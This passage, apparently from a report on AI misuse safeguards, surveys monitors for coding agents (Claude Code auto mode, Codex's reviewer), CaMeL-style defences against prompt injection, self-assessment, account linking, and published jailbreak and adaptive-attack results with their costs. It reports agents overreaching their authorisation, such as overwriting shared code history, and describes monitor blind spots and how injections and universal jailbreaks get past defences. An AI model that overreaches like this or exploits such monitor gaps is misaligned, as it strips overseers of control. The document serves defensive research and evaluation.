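Most of the classifiers described so far judge one exchange or conversation at a time. This isn't enough for an agent, because whether an action is harmful depends on what the user asked for and what the action affects. For example, the same command can delete a folder the user no longer wants or destroy the only copy of someone's work.

Checking each interaction separately also isn't enough when someone spreads misuse over many requests. A fraudster might use one conversation to write a dating profile, another to translate messages and a third to automate sending them, and each could pass for ordinary work. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), Anthropic says it stores conversations because sophisticated misuse can run across many sessions and accounts, which nobody can connect if the provider analyses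 each interaction separately and then deletes it.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands and edits files on the user's behalf. It originally asked permission before most of these steps. Users approved 93% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and many stopped paying close attention to them. In auto mode, a monitor takes the user's place and approves or blocks each action before it runs. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several paid plans in August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

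Many actions never reach the monitor. According to Anthropic's documentation, fixed rules that forbid an action or require a person's approval apply first. The agent can also read files, search text and edit the project's own files without a check, because these actions change nothing or are easy to undo. The monitor checks the rest, such as shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder.

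The monitor receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations because they might lead the monitor to treat a dangerous action as authorised. It also removes the contents of files, web pages and other tool results, which can contain prompt injections and which a separate detector scans. If the agent follows an instruction on a web page to upload a file of passwords, the monitor still receives the upload, which the user didn't ask for, without the page. But the monitor can't check where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job by its number, for example, the monitor can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

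More than twenty rules describe what to block, covering actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, trust outside code or services the user never mentioned, bypass review, or interfere with other people's work. Anything the agent decides to do on its own counts as unauthorised until the user approves it. For example, a request to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a program's code) doesn't authorise the agent to delete a batch of them from a shared server. Anthropic has since added a category of actions that the monitor should never approve, such as sending code or secrets to outsiders.

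The monitor is a two-stage cascade. A language model, instructed to block when in doubt, first gives a one-word verdict on an action. If it flags the action, the same model reasons in text and then judges it again.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreach missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

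The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 52 overreach cases come from real sessions in which the agent went further than an Anthropic employee had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the monitor treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

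When the monitor blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and instructs it to look for a safer approach instead of working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system hands the decision to a person, or ends the session if nobody is available. Letting the agent continue after a block makes false alarms tolerable. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 200 actions has about a 55% chance of at least one wrong block, so long tasks would rarely finish if each block stopped the agent.

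An agent can delegate part of a task to a second agent, which receives the first agent's instruction as if a user had written it. The monitor therefore checks the instruction before the second agent starts. Once the second agent finishes, the monitor reviews everything it did before the first agent receives the results.

### The reviewer in OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs inside a sandbox, where ordinary code limits the files and network connections it can use. A second model reviews only its requests to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have stopped the agent under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the 720 and rejected seven.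 After four of the rejections the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

The reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's monitor. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it sees the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts, provided the lookup doesn't change anything. It could therefore check where a job number came from, but it can also be exposed to text from a malicious web page. Red-teamers misled it into approving some commands.

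After a rejection, Codex may continue only with a materially safer alternative. The system interrupts Codex after three rejections in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can approve one retry of the exact action that was rejected, and the reviewer then checks the action again with that approval as context.

OpenAI's reviewer rejected 90.3% of synthetic overreach cases and missed 9.7%. Anthropic's monitor missed 17%, but its cases came from real work, so the difference doesn't show that OpenAI's reviewer is better. The reviewer also approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. Some of the 0.9% it rejected may have been correct rejections, because people approve these requests so readily.

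The reviewer does not check what the agent does inside the sandbox. A model that was strategically hiding its aims could act on them there, or write a request that looked harmless. Trębacz and colleagues therefore warn against relying on the reviewer to protect against such a model, and recommend monitoring the agent's reasoning as well.

### How the monitors compare with people

A monitor that misses 17% of overreach is less reliable than a careful person, but few people stay careful for long. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers rejected six that auto mode allowed. The testers were not working on their own projects, which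 may have made them careless. But their rejection rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with their getting tired of the prompts.

Anthropic found a smaller difference in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

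Outside companies have also attacked the monitor. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and gave some of the successful ones to Anthropic, which then strengthened the monitor. Among attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

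Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt injections, trying each one ten times. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09% even without the monitor, so the models provided nearly all the resistance. The effect of a monitor is clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose reviewer reduced the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%, stopping about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, not against either monitor, and OpenAI updated its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

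### Fixed filters for known secrets

An attacker may be able to deceive a monitor that is a language model, but ordinary code applies the same fixed test to every output, whatever the attacker claims. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three secrets, including an access token, in the standing instructions of Gemini 2.5 Pro and switched off the model's built-in safety filters. An automated attacker then tried to extract the secrets over up to 500 rounds of ten attacks, reworking its most successful prompts after each round.

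Every defence that relied on a model's judgement failed within 300 rounds. An input check that combined fixed patterns with a language-model classifier failed first, in round 39. Stern warnings before and after the secrets lasted longest, until round 277. A filter that blocked any response containing text from the standing instructions leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, whether alone or combined with the other defences. (The paper describes six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would make 30,000, so the lower figure may cover only one of the two arrangements.)

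The perfect score is partly due to how Deep and colleagues measured leaks. Their scoring program searched each response for the secrets and for long phrases copied from the instructions, and the filter searched for nearly the same things. If the model had revealed a secret in disguised form, the filter could have let it through and the scoring program would not have counted it. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, whose testing tools the paper recommends.

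The filter can still guarantee, as no guard model can, that a known secret won't appear in its original form, because the developer knows exactly what text to block. Nobody can list every possible wording of instructions for making a nerve agent, so a fixed filter can't block them all. Similarly, a rule can block a particular command or web address, but not every action a user would object to. A simpler way to protect secrets, which Deep and colleagues also recommend, is to keep them out of the model's instructions where possible.

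### Limiting what injected text can do

Code can also restrict an agent without recognising anything harmful. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, lets the agent read hostile text but prevents that text from choosing the agent's actions. It builds on a pattern that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, which divides the work between two models. The planning model reads only the user's request and turns it into a program. If the user asks for a summary of the meeting notes to go to Anna, the program might be:

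```
notes   = find_file("meeting notes")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this", notes)
send_email("Anna", summary)
```

The quarantined model reads the notes but has no tools, and the planning model never reads them. Ordinary code runs the program line by line. An instruction hidden in the notes, such as one to email the company's accounts to a stranger, can't add a line to the program. It can only change the value of the variable `summary`, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains.

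A false summary can still do damage, and so can a false value in a more sensitive place. For example, an attacker could change the recipient's address if the program took it from the notes. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and who may read it, and checks these labels against a policy before each tool call. A policy might forbid sending private data to anyone not already entitled to see it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that the design has no formal proof that these checks catch every leak.

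The protection can also break down when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents that each used CaMeL. One agent fetched a list of job applicants from a database that contained an injected instruction. The coordinating agent then included a summary of the list in its request to a third agent, whose planning model treated the injected instruction as part of a trusted request and emailed the data to an outsider. Claude Code's check on delegated instructions addresses a similar risk. Peters-Gill and colleagues prevented the attack by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. The agents completed fewer tasks under these restrictions, though only modestly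 fewer with the strongest models.

CaMeL suits tasks that a model can plan in advance. It has trouble when the steps are in the untrusted data, as when a user asks an agent to do whatever an email requests. It is also hard to apply to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, because the planning model has to prepare for screens it will never see. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) found that such plans needed about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with 5 and 4 on an earlier test of text-based agents. The paper's version of CaMeL kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

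An attacker could still influence which branch the program took. In one attack, a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement led the agent to click through to a malicious site. The plan already included dismissing cookie notices, so the attacker didn't need to add a step.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes changing how an agent is built, as CaMeL does, from monitoring the agent. CaMeL also does not protect against a user who wants the agent to do harm, because its planning model treats the user's request as trusted. Providers need other methods to find those users.

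### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

One of these methods assesses a conversation after the user has received the answer. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess its own conversations. After each response, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on the conversation's safety. Claude then states whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, whether Claude refused, how urgently a person should review it, and why. The user doesn't see this assessment.

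The method takes little computation because the model's earlier computations from the conversation are still in memory, so it only needs to process the instruction and write a few tokens. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), a Chinese news article about the method, reports that it adds less than 2% to computation. Anthropic's separate text classifiers added far more in 2025, while its newer cascade adds a similar amount.

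On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a 1% false positive rate. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they leave out any misuse that both missed. A 1% false positive rate would be too high for a system that blocked conversations. If 1,000 in a million conversations were harmful, self-assessment would correctly flag about 780 and wrongly flag about 10,000. The urgency score helps staff decide which flagged conversations to read.

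Anthropic trained Claude for this on assessments by another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview. The training generalised well, according to 凤凰网. When the developers removed all examples of cyberattacks or fraud from the training data, Claude still detected those kinds of misuse almost as often. Larger models also did much better. Of four sizes compared at a 1% false positive rate, the smallest detected about 16% of violations and the largest 96%. This fits the argument in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* that detecting misuse is itself a capability, so stronger models should be better at it.

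The model that held the conversation has the whole context and usually understands it better than a small guard model would. But that context still includes the attacker's story when the model judges the conversation. O'Shei (2026) points out in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that a separate moderation model is weaker but isolated from whatever persuaded the primary model to cooperate.

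The best evidence on this comes from a test in which Anthropic used self-assessment to block attacks as they happened. Blocking reduced the attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. 凤凰网 attributes the small reduction to feedback, since each block shows an attacker which message to reword. That is probably part of the explanation, but rewording helps only if Claude answers some prompts that it also rates as harmless. The attackers evidently found plenty of them, so O'Shei's concern is justified.

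Anthropic runs self-assessment in the background so that attackers get no immediate feedback, and it keeps its separate classifiers. Since June 2026, self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. 凤凰网 mentions more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single business customer, which Anthropic reported to the US authority for such cases, and a group using Claude Code to automate romance scams. The extra context clearly helps, at least against people who aren't trying to deceive the assessment.

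### Counting flags and linking accounts

Both of those cases involved many conversations, which makes misuse much easier to detect. Suppose a monitor flags 78% of harmful conversations and 1% of harmless ones, and that its errors are independent. The probability that an account with *n* conversations of one kind gets at least *k* flags is

$$P(\text{at least } k \text{ flags}) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j}$$

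where *p* is 0.78 for harmful conversations and 0.01 for harmless ones. The table compares an account that has 20 harmless conversations with one that has five harmful ones.

| Flags needed for a review | Harmless accounts reviewed | Harmful accounts reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 99% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 93% |

Requiring three flags instead of one reduces false alarms by a factor of about 180 and still catches most of the harmful accounts. In practice, the errors are not independent, since a toxicologist who asks about poisons every day may set off the same false alarm each time. A fixed count also doesn't work for large customers, because a company with 2,000 harmless conversations a day would get about 20 false flags. Providers can allow for this by considering the rate and urgency of flags as well as their number.

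A single person can also avoid the threshold by spreading five harmful conversations over five accounts. To catch this, the provider has to link the accounts, for instance through a shared organisation, a shared payment method or nearly identical prompts. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic groups the flags from self-assessment by organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to its safety staff.

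People then decide what the flags mean. Anthropic's older statement, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, describes a similar division of labour, in which repeated violations trigger automatic action at set thresholds, while staff decide unclear cases and audit the automated systems. A ban works best against a long fraud campaign or an attacker who needs thousands of queries to find a jailbreak, because the person responsible would have to start again with a new account. How much this hinders them depends on how easily they can open one.

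Reviewers can only examine stored conversations. Stored records also let a company recheck traffic after another safeguard has failed. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes one such failure, in which Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months.

### Customers whose data the provider does not keep

Some businesses, especially in regulated industries, require that an AI provider store none of their data. Anthropic began keeping data for 30 days with Claude Fable 5 to look for misuse across sessions and accounts, which made the model difficult for many of these businesses to use. In September 2026, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards as a solution. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reported the start of a public beta on 24 November.

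Under this arrangement, the customer can store the records in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of recent traffic for stolen login details and signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons. The alerts go directly to the customer, whose own staff investigate them (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*). No Anthropic employee needs to read the conversations, which matters to customers such as law firms and banks, where rules restrict who may see privileged or non-public material.

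Anthropic says it designed the system with more than 100 customers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* cautions that these were large buyers who chose to take part. The announcement gives no detection or false positive rates, so outsiders cannot yet judge how well the automated analysis works.

The arrangement works best when the customer is the victim, such as when an outsider uses an employee's stolen login. The customer wants to stop the misuse and knows its employees' duties better than Anthropic does. The arrangement offers less protection if the people running the customer's account are responsible for the misuse, because they would receive the alerts about themselves. Also, if an attacker used stolen logins from several companies, each company's records would contain only part of the evidence, and the staff investigating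 its alerts could not see the rest.

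## How the safeguards fare against adaptive attackers

Most of the results reported so far come from the people who built the safeguards. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations attacked twelve published defences, adapting their methods to each one. The designers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

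The group used four kinds of attack: gradient-based methods, reinforcement learning, automated search and human red-teaming. For each defence, they chose the methods they expected to work best. They also checked successful attacks by hand, because an automated attacker can learn to exploit the scoring program instead of the defence. Against StruQ, for example, their attacker earned a high score by repeating a phrase many times, which didn't show that the defence had failed.

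### Results for the twelve defences

Three of the defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting puts special markers around trusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Automated search succeeded against each at least 95% of the time when it protected Gemini 2.5 Pro. RPO adds an automatically optimised instruction meant to stop jailbreaks. An attack using reinforcement learning beat it 98% of the time, and a gradient-based attack beat it 96% of the time.

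Three of the safeguards, circuit breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign, change how the model is trained. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded in every case against circuit breakers and StruQ. Meta SecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a benchmark of fixed attacks, and automated search raised this to 96%. Unlike R2D2 and GPT-Red, none of the three keeps searching for new attacks on the model during training, so these results may not apply to methods that do. Nasr and colleagues argue that only such methods have produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in training.

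Four of the defences are detectors that screen for prompt injections: one from Protect AI, Meta's Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the primary model, search succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against PIGuard.

The last two safeguards rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know, but this gave them little protection. Data Sentinel asks a secondary model to repeat a secret word while it reads the untrusted text, and flags the text if the model fails. Attacks using reinforcement learning got around it in every case. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If both runs make the same tool call, the call probably came from an injection. Search-based attacks on the open model Llama 3.3 70B beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't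 know how it worked, and 95% once the attacker had its description and code.

Nasr and colleagues tested seven of the defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplace and travel tasks for agents, with the same two primary models. The fixed attack in the table is a standard injection template that comes with the benchmark.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
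|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. A developer who used only that attack would have concluded that the model needed no protection, yet adaptive search beat the unprotected model 75% of the time. PIGuard held up best on Gemini, but the agent then completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. The attack figures come from 80 combinations of user task and attack, so differences of a few points could be chance. (For Protect AI's detector, the researchers also left out some attacks that could not have worked.)

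The tests did not include CaMeL or similar designs, which fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text. In most of these scenarios, an injection could not have changed the plan, so the attack would have failed.

### Five hundred people against automated search

For the human red-teaming, Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants beat all 40 challenges, each of which combined a model, a task and, in many cases, a defence.

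Most submissions failed. Against versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, at most 2.4% succeeded in any challenge with published rates. To count as a success there, the agent also had to finish the user's task. But hundreds of people were trying, and one success was enough to beat a challenge.

Most of the defences did not make the participants' work visibly harder. In 17 of the 30 published comparisons of the same model and task with and without a defence, attacks succeeded more often with the defence. Different people attempted different challenges, so this doesn't mean the defences did harm. The exception was MELON, which lowered the success rate in five of six comparisons, in one case from 11.1% to 0.4%, although all six used the same task.

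People and automated search both attempted the same 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while search succeeded in 69% with up to 800 queries per scenario. This comparison favours the people because search had one run at each scenario and the participants had many. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than search.

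### Conditions that favoured the attackers

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computation that would take, so they allowed a large amount. They also gave the search each detector's confidence score, which a commercial service can hide. The competitors did not need those scores, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked. An attacker who plants an injection on a web page can't watch a stranger's agent, but can often practise on their own copy of the same product.

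The success rates for different defences are not strictly comparable, because the group followed each defence's original evaluation where it could. For example, the group tested RPO and circuit breakers on requests for harmful content, but tested the detectors on prompt injections in agent tasks.

In the AgentDojo results, successful searches against Gemini 2.5 Pro typically needed 13 queries without a defence. With a defence, the median was between 14 and 46. These medians leave out the scenarios where search failed, so they understate the defences' effect, but a few dozen queries would not deter an attacker.

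### An automated attack on deployed classifiers

Most of the twelve were research defences or small detectors. In February 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported, in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, an automated attack on two of the strongest safeguards in commercial use. The attack produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers with about 660,000 queries and $330, and against the classifier that screened prompts for GPT-5 with about 800,000 queries and $210.

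In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) attacked the classifiers protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 27 November 2025. Anthropic described its cascade with an activation probe in January 2026, so the result probably applies to an earlier system. Davies and colleagues used accounts exempt from bans, and the classifiers flagged many of their queries. If a provider closed each account after 100 queries, 660,000 queries would take 6,600 accounts, which would cost far more than $330. They therefore conclude that defenders have to look for suspicious patterns across many queries, because judging each exchange separately is unlikely to stop such an attack.

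The prices also don't include the expertise required. The attack took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. Anthropic and OpenAI have since added countermeasures.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

A price is more useful when it comes from the same test on several models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues made such a comparison for FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, in *AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026). They collected 67 known jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

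The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical requests that would be harmful whatever the user's reason for asking, and the other half stated a harmful aim more openly. Running every combination on every request was impractical, so Timm and colleagues first tried each one on eight requests in a domain. If it succeeded on at least half, they tried it on another 24, and if it succeeded on at least half of those, they tested it on all 72. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72.

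| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

About 6% of the random combinations worked as universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's combinations, which the expert had not tailored to any particular model.

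The average cost is the amount spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. But an attacker needs only one, and ten small variations on a single trick are not ten separate weaknesses. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what an attacker would spend before confirming a first success. In simplified notation,

$$\text{cost} = \bar c \times \big[\,8 + s\,(103-8)\,\big] \times \frac{1}{w} \times r$$

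Here *c̄* is the average price of a query. The attacker tries each combination on eight requests, then tests the share *s* that pass on another 95, for 103 in total. *w* is the probability that a combination passes both tests, and *r* is a correction that raises the cost when the successful combinations closely resemble one another. If a query cost 10 cents, 10% of combinations passed the first test, 2% passed both and *r* was 1, the attacker would use an average of 17.5 queries per combination and try 50 combinations, for a total of about $88.

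By this estimate, a universal jailbreak cost between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5 and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. These ranges exclude biology, where no random combination worked on either model. The prices vary considerably with the method. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for cyberattack help from Grok, while the second estimate is $206. The ranking of the models is more reliable, since it stayed the same under every setting Timm and colleagues tried.

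Two models resisted every combination, so the cost of breaking them can only be bounded statistically. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all such combinations do (1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003). Timm and colleagues use this limit to estimate a minimum cost of about $14,200 per domain for an attacker who searches in the same way.

The biology results may overstate Grok 4.5's robustness. The automated graders missed 33% of the successful biology jailbreaks that people had found in a sample. If they missed the same share in the main test, an attack that worked every time would score only 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The miss rate can't have been quite that high, since the earlier Grok 4.3 had ten universal biology jailbreaks under the expert's attacks. Grok 4.5 had none, which could be a real improvement.

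The graders also judged whether answers were specific and relevant but didn't check whether they were correct, so a model that gave confident but wrong instructions could count as jailbroken.

### Why known techniques give only an upper bound

An attacker will choose the cheapest method available, and a test covers only some of the methods:

$$\min_{a\,\in\,\text{all attacks}} \text{cost}(a) \;\le\; \min_{a\,\in\,\text{tested attacks}} \text{cost}(a)$$

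If FAR.AI's toolkit finds a universal jailbreak for $278, that is about the most an attacker with the toolkit would need to spend on average, and a better method might cost less. An attacker without the toolkit would have to build one first. The test gives no upper bound for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol because no attack worked. The $14,200 figure is a minimum for one search method, and another could cost much less.

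Timm and colleagues left out the most obvious alternative, adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's answers, because they are too expensive to run thousands of times. They acknowledge that such attacks can work especially well against the most robust models. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, also describes the leaderboard as deliberately easier than the hardest possible test.

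Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's red-teamers found one that produced forbidden cyberattack help for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied.

GPT-5.6 had a similar history. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* cites OpenAI's system card, which reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks such as developing an exploit. OpenAI says it reproduced and blocked those particular attacks before release, so the version that FAR.AI tested was probably harder to break. Still, 1,500 combinations of known techniques failed on the released version, whereas skilled testers sometimes needed only hours to break earlier ones.

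*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) also found a difference between fixed and adaptive attacks. It tested four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests, with three judge models voting on each apparent success. Disguising a request in a fixed way almost never worked, and most of the other successes came from attacks that adapted over several attempts. The requests covered ten kinds of harm, and the safeguards are probably weaker for many of these than for biological weapons. A success on one request is also a much weaker result than a universal jailbreak.

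### Expert time and joint testing

AISI measures robustness by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. For the earlier one, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that made the model comply with 98% of harmful biology requests. For the later one, an expert had to spend more than seven hours developing a new attack, which made the model comply with 89% of them.

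That is about 40 times as much work, but the comparison involves only two models, which AISI doesn't name. AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, so the extra work delayed its experts but didn't stop them. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

The improvement was also uneven. AISI's experts needed five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biology in one model, but 10 minutes for another type of harmful request. Jailbreaking an open-weight model took 20 minutes, compared with five hours for a well-defended closed one. The time needed for the same category of request differed by a factor of about ten between two recent models from different companies.

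More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public red-teaming competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (*R*² = 0.097). AISI attributes the differences in robustness mostly to how much effort companies put into building and testing their safeguards. FAR.AI's results fit this explanation, since Anthropic and OpenAI had each been working on layered safeguards for a year or more.

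Some of that work happens jointly with AISI. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, Davies gave two examples: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent. Davies's team at AISI found attacks on both companies' systems, reported them and helped with the fixes. AISI also expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and in May 2026 it announced one with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing.

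Such testing gives AISI access that outside researchers rarely get, such as accounts that the provider won't ban. It also means that a published jailbreak has often stopped working by the time anyone reads about it. How long AISI took to find the jailbreak is then more informative than its existence, but companies and AISI do not publish that time consistently.

### Models released since September 2026

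OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol to both jailbreaks and prompt injections, including over long tasks. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. The share of requests that got through therefore fell by almost four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%.

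These figures come from OpenAI's own tests, which reran known jailbreaks from earlier testing and used its latest automated attackers. OpenAI also mentions external testing, but it doesn't report how long an outside expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for Astra, so we can't extend AISI's comparison of expert time to this model. AISI had not published a newer edition of its trends report by late October 2026.

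### Whether the extra cost matters

One reading of this evidence is that the right attacker can break any defence, including those that have survived so far. Nasr and colleagues got past all twelve defences they tested, and AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has examined. Both groups found weaknesses that the defences' designers had missed.

The other reading is that the best defences have made attacks difficult enough to matter. The time AISI's experts needed for an attack rose from minutes to hours, and combinations of public techniques that broke Grok 4.5 for $58 failed completely against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Gleave, who has spent a decade breaking such systems, was pessimistic about defences against misuse until recently, according to The Cognitive Revolution, so these results have evidently impressed him.

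These readings share most of the facts but differ on whether a defence that a skilled attacker can beat is still worth having. The answer depends on who the attackers are. A state or a well-funded criminal group could easily pay for seven hours of expert work. But most people who might want help with a biological weapon have neither AISI's experience nor accounts that are safe from bans, so a safeguard that only experts can beat would still stop most of them.

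This protection weakens if an expert shares a working jailbreak, because others can then use it without having to find one themselves. The sooner the developer notices and blocks the jailbreak, the less useful it is to attackers. The difficulty of finding a jailbreak therefore matters more when the developer also monitors accounts and repairs weaknesses quickly.

A more serious objection is that an attacker can use a different model. Raising an attacker's cost on Claude from $58 to $14,000 achieves little if Grok gives equally useful help for $58. The safeguards on the strongest models protect the public mainly when those models can do something dangerous that weaker or less protected ones can't. AISI argues that the safeguards still help by delaying when a new dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, which gives governments and companies time to prepare.

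An attacker using prompt injection has less choice of model, because the victim has already picked it. Good safeguards on that model therefore protect its users even if other companies' models are weak. But the evidence that attacks now take a lot of effort comes almost entirely from jailbreaks. For prompt injection, the closest public measure is the few dozen queries that Nasr and colleagues needed in 2025. Newer models such as GPT-5.6 and Astra resist known injections much better, but no outside group has published how much effort it takes to find a new one that works.

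The case that attacks have become meaningfully harder is strongest for biological weapons, where companies have focused their efforts and AISI measured the largest increase in expert time. It is much weaker for cyberattacks. In 2026, AISI was still finding universal jailbreaks within hours for GPT-5.6, a model that could carry out long attacks by itself once jailbroken.

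## What the safeguards cost

Safeguards also burden the developer and users who mean no harm. False alarms are the most visible problem, because harmless requests vastly outnumber dangerous ones.

### Why most flags are wrong

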